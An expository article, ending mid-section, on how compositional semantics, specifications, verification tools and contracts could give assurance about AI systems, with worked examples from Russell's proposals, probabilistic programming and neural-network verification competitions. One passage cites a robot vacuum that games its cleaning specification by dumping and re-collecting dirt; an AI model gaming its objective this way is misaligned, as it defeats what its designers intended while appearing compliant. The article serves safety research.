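# What compositional semantics of AI components buys for verification and assurance

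## The proposal to build AI from parts that are understood

In computer science, a semantics is a rule that gives each program a mathematical meaning. A semantics is compositional if the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Arithmetic is compositional in this sense, so anyone who knows what the numerals and signs stand for can work out 3 + 4 × 5 without having seen it before.

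Some AI researchers want to build AI systems from parts they understand, so that engineers can derive what a system will do from its design. The most prominent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. These researchers are mainly interested in safety. Such a design would let a developer give a regulator a proof of the system's behaviour before release, whereas developers of today's large neural networks can offer mostly test results.

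Building AI from parts that are understood would be a return to older practice, by Russell's account. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) described most of AI's history as analytical. Researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically, and combined them, much as aeronautical engineers do. With deep learning, training now adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside a network until the whole network performs well, and nobody decides what its parts should mean.

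The two approaches can be combined. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world Go champion in 2017, searches a tree of possible future moves in the traditional way, but uses trained networks to select which branches to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. A component, meaning a part of a system with stated inputs and outputs, can therefore be either written code or a trained network. Trained components, called learned components, cause most of the proposal's problems.

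### Russell's statements of it

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made an early version of this proposal in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016; first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015), a research agenda that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They argued that it should be possible to prove properties of AI designs, particularly those with a "componentized architecture", in which guarantees about individual components combine, according to their connections, into properties of the whole system. The components they described were those of a textbook agent: a predictive model, an estimate of the current state of the world, a utility function that ranks outcomes, a policy that selects actions, and some learning elements. As evidence that proofs about real software are possible, they cited seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code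 has been checked against a formal specification.

They also admitted that for richer agents, such as ones that deliberate and react in overlapping layers, "we lack the formal 'algebra'" to define, explore and rank the possible designs. Such an algebra would be a set of operations for joining components, with laws a designer could use to work out which properties each join preserves. Without one, every new architecture needs its own proof, more or less from scratch.

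By 2023 Russell was calling the idea "well-founded AI". A slide from Russell's talk *Safe AI* that year lists four ingredients. The system is built on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", such as a probabilistic programming language. Its overall properties follow from well-defined components and composition structures. It runs on verified software, and it is part of a digital ecosystem in which hardware will not run software without a certificate of safety.

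Probabilistic programming languages illustrate what "semantic substrate" means, because a program in such a language stands for a probability distribution. The same slides give the example of a model of people who open many fake accounts. An honest person has one login, a dishonest person typically has about a hundred, and two logins that do business with each other and share an owner recommend each other with probability 0.99. Each line of the program has a definite meaning on its own, and together the lines define a distribution over populations of people, logins and recommendations. From that distribution one can calculate how likely it is that two given logins belong to the same person. The program's meaning is exact whether or not real fraudsters behave as the model assumes, though its usefulness is a separate matter.

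Others are trying to enlarge this kind of substrate. ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) describes probabilistic programs that engineers can design, debug and test in modules, with code partly written by hand, partly learned from data and partly synthesized from natural language. Russell's own work in this direction has philanthropic funding from Schmidt Sciences, whose project page, *Stuart Russell*, describes the approach as an "alternative bet" to deep learning.

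The fullest written definition of well-founded AI is in the Senate testimony, where it is described as allowing "the derivation of overall agent properties from well-defined components and composition structures". The gap remained eight years after the remark about the missing algebra, since according to the testimony nobody yet understood enough to write a regulation requiring AI developers to follow an accepted design template with reasonably guaranteed safety, as regulators can for standard nuclear plants.

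Russell (2024) made the boldest version of this proposal in a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, which urged researchers to build systems "out of elements we understand that are composed in ways we understand", and to analyse the result as engineers analyse an aeroplane or a nuclear power plant. Russell compared the present course of AI development to an aviation industry that had given up on machines and bred ever larger birds. The breeders cannot give the regulator evidence of safety, because nobody designed the birds and they keep eating the passengers in tests. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum, argues that regulation should require developers to prove, at a minimum, that their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

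The 2015 article is about guarantees for components, while the later versions are about components with a known meaning. A component can have one without the other. A trained neural network already has an exact meaning in one sense, since it computes a definite function that anyone with the parameters can write down. But it lacks a short, true and useful statement of what that function does. Much of the disagreement over the proposal is about whether such statements exist for the parts that matter.

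### What a proof about a system looks like

A statement of that kind is a specification, which states precisely what a component or system must do. Many different components could satisfy it. Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a formal specification. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants, uses the word more loosely, for any qualitative or quantitative justification that a system meets its specification. It keeps the traditional contrast with validation, which means checking whether the specification was the right one.

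Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem for an agent:

> If the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ.

The environment is everything outside the system that affects it, φ collects the assumptions about it, and ψ is the requirement.

Suppose a robot cart carries goods around a warehouse, and ψ is that it never hits a person while moving. The cart has three relevant parts. A speed governor keeps it at or below 4 metres per second. A detector takes at most 0.2 seconds to report any person within 10 metres. The brakes then slow the cart by at least 3 metres per second every second. The assumptions φ are that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second and that nobody first comes into view closer than 10 metres away.

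The rest is basic physics. The cart travels at most 0.8 metres before the brakes engage and about 2.7 metres while braking, which takes 1.5 seconds in all. A person walking straight at it covers about 3.1 metres in that time. Together they cover about 6.6 metres, less than 10, so the cart stops before they meet. The calculation relies only on the statement of what the detector does, not on its internal workings.

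The cart can still hurt somebody even if such a theorem is correct. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf 4 metres ahead, φ is false and the theorem no longer gives any assurance about ψ. ψ may also be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up, which satisfies its specification. They add that no proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check ψ against.

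Stronger assumptions φ make the theorem easier to prove, but it then covers fewer of the situations the system will meet. A regulator who reads only the conclusion of a proof therefore learns rather little.

For these reasons, verification is only part of what a regulator wants. The regulator wants assurance, which is justified confidence that the real system will not cause a specified harm more often than a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give once in a million demands as an example of such a rate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report on how engineers of safety-critical systems approach AI.

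### Why not just test it?

For modest rates, testing can be enough. Suppose a system fails on each independent trial with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean trials that a system with failure rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

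Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible. For a rate of one in a billion, it takes about three billion. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to roughly 4.7/p trials, where p is the target failure rate. If engineers then repair the fault, the count should strictly start again, because the repaired system is a different one.

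Bloomfield and Rushby explain that catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. That life is between 100 million and a billion flights, so the target is about one failure in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Even then, a billion hours without failure would give only about even odds of another billion without failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the target is met would take about 340,000 years of testing.

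Self-driving cars are not much easier to show to be safe by testing. The US has a little over ten road deaths per billion miles driven, so showing by driving alone that a car is ten times safer would take about three billion miles without a death. Testing alone is impossible for the gravest risks. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a question-and-answer session, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Russell suggested that the tolerable chance of human extinction might be one in 100 million a year. Nobody can run the 300 million trial years needed to show that a system meets that limit, and nobody would be left to learn from a failed trial.

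The trials must also resemble real use, including how often each kind of use occurs, and future conditions must resemble past ones. Both requirements are hard to meet for AI systems whose users look for weaknesses.

Aircraft nonetheless get certified, and their record justifies it. The difference is that engineers also examine the design, so they begin testing with good reason to think there are few or no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if the examination leaves engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours of testing support an expectation of about 10n more. A new aircraft type might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Each year's experience in service then supports the claim for the next.

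So understanding a design is worth, very roughly, a factor of ten in testing at each step, and the steps build on one another. This strongly supports Russell's programme. But it is hard to reconcile with a remark in the 2024 talk that, with systems safe by construction, "we don't have to do any testing", since aviation, Russell's own model, relies on both understood designs and testing.

Reaching that level of understanding takes a lot of work even for conventional systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the kind that aviation achieves. Russell's proposal is in effect that AI developers could make this work manageable by understanding the parts one at a time and using the system's structure to infer how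 the whole behaves.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim that understood parts yield a trustworthy system needs all of the following:

1. Each part has an exact meaning, and these meanings, together with the way the parts are joined, fix the meaning of the whole.
2. What the whole needs from each part has a statement much simpler than the part itself.
3. Those statements together entail the property wanted of the whole.
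4. Each deployed part meets its statement, and still does so after training.
5. The assumptions hold where the system runs.

If all five are true, the deployed system has the desired property. It remains unclear how often all five are true for systems people want to use.

In the warehouse cart example, it is easy to give the detector an exact meaning, even if it is a neural network. Simple statements reduce the effort of a proof. "Reports any person within 10 metres" is a few words long, while the network behind it may have millions of parameters. Without such a shortcut, a proof about the whole system would have to work through every part in full detail, and dividing the system up would gain nothing. The step from the statements about the parts to the claim about the whole cart is the stopping-distance calculation.

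It is difficult to show that the detector reports every person. Nobody has formally defined "person" in terms of camera pixels, so a proof tool cannot yet check the requirement as written in English. Russell and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2015. They noted that statistical learning theory gives guarantees for learned components, but mostly in unrealistically simple settings, and that even there the guarantees mean little without prohibitively large samples.

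Go programs show that a system built from components can fail even when one of them is well understood. Members of Russell's research group showed that an amateur could beat programs rated far above any human by playing in an unusual but legal style. In one game in the *Safe AI* slides, a player rated about 2300 faces a program rated about 5200 that also has a nine-stone head start. Like AlphaGo, the leading Go programs combine conventional search, which is well understood, with trained networks. But there was no guarantee about how well the networks judge unfamiliar positions.

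The main sceptical position is that this lack will not end soon. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the necessary understanding is "currently infeasible for AI and ML" because training leaves a system's internal workings opaque. They regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative, and would rather place simpler, well-understood guards around learned components than rely on proofs about those components.

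## What it is for a part to have a known meaning

Premise 1 requires only that parts have exact meanings that combine. Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey worked out how to give programs such meanings around 1970, and their method, denotational semantics, also covers neural networks. A network can therefore satisfy premise 1 even if, as sceptics complain, training leaves its workings opaque. This makes premise 1 the easiest of the five to satisfy, and a much weaker requirement than people usually have in mind when they ask for parts they can understand.

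### Programs as mathematical objects

Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, start from the difference between numerals and numbers. Numerals are marks on paper, and numbers are what the marks stand for. The binary numeral 1101, the decimal numeral 13 and the Roman numeral XIII all stand for the same number. For binary numerals, the semantics is a function V from strings of digits to numbers, with four clauses:

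V(0) = 0, V(1) = 1, V(n0) = 2 × V(n), V(n1) = 2 × V(n) + 1

Here n is any shorter numeral. For example, V(110) is 6, so V(1101) is 13. Schoolchildren add numerals column by column, following rules about digits. We need V to state that those rules are correct, meaning that the string they produce always stands for the sum of the two original numbers, and the clauses defining V let us prove it.

Programs change things, so Scott and Strachey let each command stand for a function from states to states. A state s lists the current value of every variable. Write ⟦c⟧ for the denotation of a command c, meaning the mathematical object it stands for. A tiny language then needs only these clauses:

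- **Do nothing:** ⟦skip⟧(s) = s.
- **Assignment:** ⟦x := e⟧(s) is s with the value of x replaced by the value of e in s.
- **Sequence:** ⟦c; d⟧(s) = ⟦d⟧(⟦c⟧(s)).
- **Conditional:** ⟦if b then c else d⟧(s) is ⟦c⟧(s) if b is true in s, and ⟦d⟧(s) if not.

The warehouse cart's speed governor could be a program in this language. Let v be the speed setting and a the change that the driver software requests:

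v := v + a; if v > 4 then v := 4 else skip

If v is 3 and a is 2, the assignment makes v equal to 5 and the conditional brings it down to 4. For a general state, the sequence clause gives a function that sets v to the smaller of v + a and 4, and leaves a alone. Another programmer might have written:

if v + a > 4 then v := 4 else v := v + a

This is a different program with the same denotation. Because the denotation of a whole depends only on the denotations of its parts, an engineer can replace either governor with the other inside any program in the language without changing the function the whole computes or re-examining the rest of the program. The main practical benefit of a compositional semantics is that a proof about the whole still holds after such a replacement.

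Loops are harder. The command "while b do c" should mean the same as "if b then (c; while b do c) else skip", so its denotation w must satisfy

w(s) = w(⟦c⟧(s)) if b is true in s, and w(s) = s if not.

Since w appears on both sides, this is an equation to solve, and it can have more than one solution. Take the loop "while v ≠ 0 do v := v − 1", where v is an integer. The loop stops at 0 if v starts at 3, but runs forever if v starts at −1. The equation requires w(0) = 0, and therefore w(1) = 0, w(2) = 0 and so on. For negative numbers it requires only that w(−1) = w(−2) = w(−3) and so on, so a function that sends every negative number to 17 and every other integer to 0 is also a solution.

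Scott and Strachey pick the least solution, the one that leaves as much as possible undefined. The construction starts with the function that is undefined everywhere. Substituting it into the right-hand side of the equation gives a function defined only at 0, substituting that result gives one defined at 0 and 1, and so on. In the limit, the function is defined at 0 and every positive number and undefined at every negative one, which matches what the machine does. This solution is called the least fixed point, where a fixed point is a function that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. It always exists for equations that come from programs, because functions can be ordered by how much they define and these equations preserve that order.

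### When equal denotations justify a swap

The two governors are not interchangeable in every system. With v at 3 and a at 2, the first version briefly stores a speed of 5 before cutting it to 4. If the motor reads v from another processor at that moment, it receives a command for 5 metres per second. The second version never stores a number above 4. Their shared denotation omits this difference because it relates only starting states to final states.

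Computer scientists use two conditions, adequacy and full abstraction, to relate denotations to what programs observably do. Two pieces of program are observationally equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes the observable result of any program that contains it. A semantics is adequate if pieces with the same denotation are always observationally equivalent. It is fully abstract if, in addition, observationally equivalent pieces always have the same denotation.

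The state-to-state semantics above is adequate for a program running alone, but not when another process can read v while the program is still running. That case needs a finer semantics, in which a command denotes the whole sequence of states it passes through. The two governors would then have different denotations, and we could no longer use the semantics to justify swapping them.

Failures of full abstraction do less damage. The standard example is PCF, a small language whose programs evaluate one thing at a time. Its usual model contains a function called "parallel or", which returns true as soon as either input is true, even if the other never finishes computing. No PCF program can compute this function, because it would have to evaluate one input first and might never finish. Some pairs of PCF programs have different denotations only because they would behave differently if given "parallel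 or" as an input, so no PCF program can expose the difference. Theorists did not find models without this defect until the 1990s.

An engineer who relies on a semantics that is adequate but not fully abstract will reject some harmless swaps, but one who relies on an inadequate semantics will approve harmful ones. Safety work therefore needs adequacy, and "observable" must cover everything that could contribute to harm, which often includes timing. A detector that takes 2 seconds may compute the same function from images to reports as one that takes 0.2 seconds, but the cart's stopping-distance proof fails with the slower one.

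### Programs that stand for probabilities

The denotation of a probabilistic program is a distribution. Suppose a machine develops a fault with probability 0.01, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a fault and 0.02 if there is none. The alarm is sounding, and we want a program to infer whether there is a fault. The program draws a value for "fault", which is true with probability 0.01. It then multiplies the weight of that outcome by 0.95 if "fault" is true and by 0.02 if it is false, and returns the value of "fault".

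The program's denotation gives "fault" a weight of 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 and "no fault" a weight of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The weights add up to 0.0293, the overall chance of an alarm. Dividing 0.0095 by 0.0293 gives the probability of a fault when the alarm sounds, about 0.32. About two in three alarms are false because faults are rare, even though the alarm catches 95% of them.

The rule for joining such programs is again compositional. If the first part gives weight μ(x) to each result x, and the second part, starting from x, gives weight f(x, y) to each result y, then the sequence gives y the weight

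Σₓ μ(x) × f(x, y).

This is enough for programs with finitely many outcomes. Many popular probabilistic languages also allow both continuous quantities and functions that take other functions as inputs. That combination was a problem for a long time because standard probability theory has no suitable space containing all the functions from real numbers to real numbers. *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (2016) gets around this with a more abstract construction and proves the resulting semantics adequate. So the most expressive of these languages have only fairly recently had the exact meaning that Russell wants from a "semantic substrate".

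A program can also have an exact denotation that nobody can compute in practice. The alarm program has two outcomes to add up, but a model with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ combinations. Software therefore estimates the answer with an inference algorithm, and these algorithms are easy to get wrong. *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference* (Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) notes that an early version of one such algorithm, lightweight Metropolis–Hastings, used an incorrect formula for deciding which samples to keep.

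Ścibior and colleagues prove inference algorithms correct one piece at a time. They treat an algorithm as a chain of steps, each of which turns one representation of the probabilistic program into another. Every type of representation comes with a meaning function m, which gives the distribution that it represents. A step t is valid if

m(t(a)) = m(a) for every representation a.

For example, one step might turn a branching tree of random choices into a list of weighted outcomes. Another might merge entries with the same outcome by adding their weights. Each step leaves the total weight on "fault" unchanged, so running one after the other does too. The paper combines steps like these to build and validate Sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chain Monte Carlo, two widely used families of sampling algorithms.

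This is a good example of what Russell hopes for, because the proof about the whole algorithm reduces to small proofs about its steps. But the validity condition covers only the distribution. According to the paper, it guarantees nothing about how quickly an algorithm converges or how long it runs. A valid sampler that has to answer within 0.2 seconds may still give an estimate far from 0.32, so a system that acts on the sampler's estimates needs separate evidence about their accuracy.

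### Neural networks also have exact meanings

A trained network is a program in an even simpler language. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defines networks with a few clauses. The basic operations are producing a constant, multiplying by a constant, copying a number, adding two numbers and applying a fixed activation function. The most common activation is relu(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Two networks can run side by side, or one can feed into the other. Each clause gives the function for a whole from the functions for its pieces, as the clauses for commands do, and a network that only feeds forward has no loops.

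These clauses use real numbers, but computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic, while the output of a running network depends slightly on the software and even on the order of operations. The competition's organisers therefore had to fix one reference version of the software. They also classified violations that appear only within a tolerance of 0.0001 separately, and these cannot overturn another tool's proof. Strictly speaking, the real-number semantics is therefore not adequate for a network as it runs on a computer. Some verifiers close this gap by allowing for rounding.

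So premise 1 does not separate the systems Russell wants from the ones that developers build now. Russell's own phrases seem to ask for different things. "Well-defined components" sounds like a request for denotations, which every trained network already has, while "elements we understand" is clearly meant to ask for more. At least four things can pass for understanding a component:

- **Denotation:** the component stands for a definite mathematical object.
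- **Short specification:** there is a true statement about the component, much simpler than the component itself, that is strong enough to be useful.
- **Reference:** the component's variables or outputs correspond to particular things in the world.
- **Human understanding:** a person can explain why the component does what it does and predict what it would do in new cases.

| Component | Denotation | Short specification | Reference | Human understanding |
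|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Sometimes | Depends on labels and wiring | Row by row |
| Trained network | Yes | For some tasks | Depends on training and use | Rarely |
| Hand-written controller | Yes | Usually | Depends on sensors and motors | If it is small |
| Probabilistic program with learned parameters | Yes | Often, for its structure | Depends on the data | Often, for its structure |

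A denotation provides little on its own, because a part can have one without having a short description. A table of sines and a table of a million random bits both define exact functions. "The sine of the angle, to six decimal places" describes the first completely. Almost no table of random bits has a complete description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. Fewer than one in a thousand of all million-bit tables can be shortened by even ten bits.

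But a proof about the whole seldom needs a complete description of a part. If the cart took its speed from a table of random numbers, "every entry is between 0 and 4" would be enough of a specification for the stopping-distance proof, and a computer could check it quickly. Premise 2 therefore requires less than a summary of the component. This makes the proposal more plausible for trained networks than their opacity suggests, because a network that is impossible to summarise can still have a simple property that the proof needs.

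The semantics does not determine what a program's variables refer to. Scott and Strachey call the states "the part of the interpretation we are on purpose leaving open", so that the same clauses can serve many machines. A wheel sensor and some wiring make v the speed of a cart; nothing in the governor's denotation does. If a mechanic fits wheels twice the size and nobody recalibrates the sensor, the cart can do 8 metres per second while v never exceeds 4, and the program still has the same denotation and meets its specification.

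Learned parameters make this worse. Suppose an engineer fits the three numbers in the alarm program to data. If the data record faults as well as alarms, the variable "fault" will track faults. If they record only alarms, the values 0.01, 0.95 and 0.02 fit exactly as well as 0.99, 0.02 and 0.95, because both sets give an alarm probability of 0.0293. With the second set, the variable named "fault" is true 99% of the time and really stands for a healthy machine. Either way the program has a precise denotation. Its structure also guarantees something for any parameters, namely that an alarm makes "fault" more likely whenever the second number is larger than the third. Neither fact tells anyone what "fault" refers to. (Learned concepts that miss their intended reference get a section of their own later.)

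Human understanding is the hardest of the four to define, and for trained networks the evidence is discouraging. Interpretability researchers often train a second, simpler network to imitate part of a language model, then label its internal features in plain language. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable those readings are across five families of open models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared in either list. For one imitation network built for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the overlap fell to 0.27 in the worst layer. For another it was still 0.70. In one example, a paraphrase changed the leading features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace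 culture. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have let a dangerous request through.

Some of this instability may come from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. But Ladner and Althoff also directly bounded the difference between the imitations and the original, and found that it was substantial and larger in later layers.

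None of the five premises mentions human understanding. A proof checker can check a proof that a component meets its specification without anyone understanding the component. For the five-premise argument, the short specification matters most, and people must understand it to know what has been established. Understanding the component itself is still valuable because it gives engineers a chance to notice an assumption that nobody wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby also want it as grounds for believing that a system has few faults to begin with.

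### Deriving a specification from the layers

Because a network is a composition of simple operations, one can try to derive a specification for the whole from facts about each layer. The simplest method is interval analysis. Each operation takes an interval containing all possible inputs, rather than a single number, and returns an interval containing all possible outputs. If the output interval is correct for each operation, it is correct for any network made out of them. Interval analysis is thus a second compositional semantics for the same network, easier to compute but less precise.

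The loss of precision can be severe. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) − relu(x) is always zero. Interval analysis finds that each relu(x) lies in [0, 1], so it concludes that the difference lies in [−1, 1], which is correct but too loose to be useful. The precision is lost in the clause for copying, which turns one interval into two independent ones and so drops the fact that both copies hold the same number.

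Lipschitz bounds have a similar weakness. A function has Lipschitz bound L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for their composition. In the example, the first layer copies x into two places, which stretches distances by √2. The relu functions don't increase distances. The last layer subtracts one number from the other, which stretches distances by at most √2. The product is 2, but the smallest valid bound is 0, because the last layer cancels the direction in which the first one stretches.

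These errors multiply with depth. If the estimate overstates the stretching by a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 joins between layers, the final bound is more than 3,000 times too large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It argues that training a transformer to have a small Lipschitz bound instead would stop it from picking out particular words sharply enough to carry out algorithms.

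Mirman and colleagues prove that training cannot always avoid these losses for interval analysis. They give a set of three labelled points on a line such that, for any network that classifies them, interval analysis fails to prove some robustness specification that it ought to be able to prove. Networks that satisfy all those specifications do exist, even with a single hidden layer. The paper also considers points spaced 2 units apart with alternating labels. With nine or more such points, interval analysis cannot prove, for any network with one hidden layer, that the label stays constant within half a unit of each point.

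Better methods keep track of how quantities depend on each other. For the same function with x between −1 and 1, interval analysis again gives [−1, 1]. But relu(x) lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the difference of two copies lies between −½ and ½, which is half as wide. A verifier can then split the problem by the sign of x. Both copies equal x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the difference is exactly zero. The leading verifiers combine linear bounds with this kind of splitting. However, each relu whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

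### How far the verifiers reach

The 2026 competition gives a fair picture of what these methods can do. Each test consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a tool scores by producing either a proof or a counterexample. Thirteen tools took part, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of roughly 3,400 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using an AI coding agent, came a close second with 3,108. So the work needed to write a good verifier may no longer be much of an obstacle.

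The results also give a rough measure of how loose layer-by-layer bounds are on real networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds with no splitting, proved 544 specifications. α,β-CROWN, which adds splitting and other refinements to the same kind of bounds, proved more than three times as many. Some of that difference reflects faster hardware, but the bounds alone were probably too loose to prove a large share of the true specifications.

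Further evidence comes from six image classifiers that a benchmark's author trained specifically to be easy to verify. The specification requires the label to stay correct when every pixel's brightness changes by up to a set amount. One network classified 85.4% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, α,β-CROWN proved the specification for 60.3% of the set and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.3%. If every other run ended in a proof or a counterexample, the remaining 10.8 points are images that the network misclassifies after a small change. More than half of the gap between accuracy and proof was therefore undecided, and the rest was due to the network's fragility. With changes of up to 8 levels, a smaller network had 57.2% accuracy, with 35.5% proved and only 1.3% timed out, so on the same assumption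 nearly all of its gap was due to fragility. Ordinary classifiers had passed 95% accuracy on the same photographs by 2021, so making these networks verifiable also sacrificed a good deal of accuracy.

Researchers chose these problems because they were interesting and not hopeless, so the success rates don't estimate the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and some of its 18 specifications involve changing a single pixel. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them reduced the number of layers to make verification possible, and they classify about 60% of images correctly.

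Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

Current methods cannot yet verify full language models. According to Ladner and Althoff, bounds that pass through many attention and other layers often become too loose to be useful, and a whole model may be too large for a single query. They can verify facts about individual layers, and they propose checking a model block by block, confirming that every possible output of one block falls within the input range assumed for the next. So far, the ranges they can handle are too small to connect these checks, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2.

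*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier with no access to the model's internals must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs, which is too many to try. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs with structure it can exploit, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

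Tools of this kind are also useful only if the property they prove matters. Many of the competition's specifications require only that a network give the same answer for all images very close to a particular one. For the cart's detector, this would mean that if the detector reports a person in one photograph, it also reports a person in every slightly altered copy. Proving this would not show that the detector will report the next person who walks past.

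Some specifications in the competition are richer. One requires a network's predicted settings for a power grid to satisfy limits on voltage and line capacity, within a tolerance. Others concern the stability of a drone's controller, or the safety of control systems with two to six state variables. Engineers can write these specifications because the inputs and outputs are physical quantities that already have names and units. The cart's detector receives pixels, and no such quantity in them corresponds to "person".

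One benchmark partly solves this by adding a second network, a generator that takes a distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The perception network then estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every generator input in a small range. This replaces thousands of pixels with five inputs, and "a vehicle 10 metres away" is formally defined as any image the generator produces when its distance input is 10. A similar proof for the cart's detector would cover every image of a person that some generator can produce. The detector's contract would then also have to assume that real people look enough like those images.

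## How a part is specified by assumptions and guarantees

Premise 2 calls for simple statements about parts, but these usually hold only under certain conditions. For example, the warehouse cart's brakes would slow it less on ice. A contract is a specification that lists these conditions separately, as assumptions about the component's surroundings, and then states what the component guarantees when they hold.

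### From preconditions to contracts

Contracts grew out of work on programs that run and then stop. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each point where control passes from one command to the next, and put a condition on every command to make sure the propositions hold. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave axioms and rules of inference for proving that such propositions hold. In Hoare's notation, P {Q} R means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R is true when Q finishes.

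Take the cart's speed governor, "v := v + a; if v > 4 then v := 4 else skip", and suppose the final speed must lie between 0 and 4. We can work backwards from the end. The conditional produces a speed in that range as long as v is at least 0 when it starts. The assignment before it sets v to v + a. The governor therefore satisfies

v + a ≥ 0 {governor} 0 ≤ v ≤ 4.

This divides the work between two programmers. One must ensure that the driver software never requests a cut larger than the current speed, and the other must ensure that the governor keeps the speed in range as long as that holds.

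Preconditions and postconditions cover only the start and end of a run, so they too miss the excessive speed that this version of the governor can briefly store. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reports that computer scientists later added conditions on how programs may interfere with each other's variables while running. Contracts for physical systems, which may never stop, became an active research field in the 2000s.

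These contracts are about behaviours. A behaviour is a full history of the values of all the relevant variables, including variables in the outside world such as the weather. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumptions and G is the set that meet the guarantees. Let M be the set of behaviours that a component allows, and E the set that its environment allows. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, give these definitions:

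- The environment is admissible if E ⊆ A, so that everything it can do meets the assumptions.
- The component satisfies the contract if A ∩ M ⊆ G, so that whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantees do too.
- A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G, so that it assumes no more and guarantees no less.

The last definition requires both contracts to be saturated, meaning that G includes every behaviour outside A. Saturating a contract does not change which components satisfy it, since a component may do anything when its assumptions fail. It ensures that two contracts with the same environments and the same components have the same A and G. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) contains a machine-checked proof that this simple comparison agrees with a more general definition of refinement.

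A contract is also worthless if no environment can meet its assumptions, because every component then satisfies it. Premise 2 therefore requires a statement about each part that is short and that applies in conditions the system will encounter.

### Joining two contracts

A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 7.5 m/s every second, needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. The brakes take up to 0.2 seconds to act, and in that time the car covers up to 3 more metres. It must therefore start to respond at least 18 metres from the obstacle.

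The car has two parts. A distance estimator, which is a trained network, turns camera images into a distance in metres. A brake controller applies the brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 20 metres. Their contracts are:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimator | The weather is clear | The estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance |
| Brake controller | The estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance | The car stops before the obstacle |

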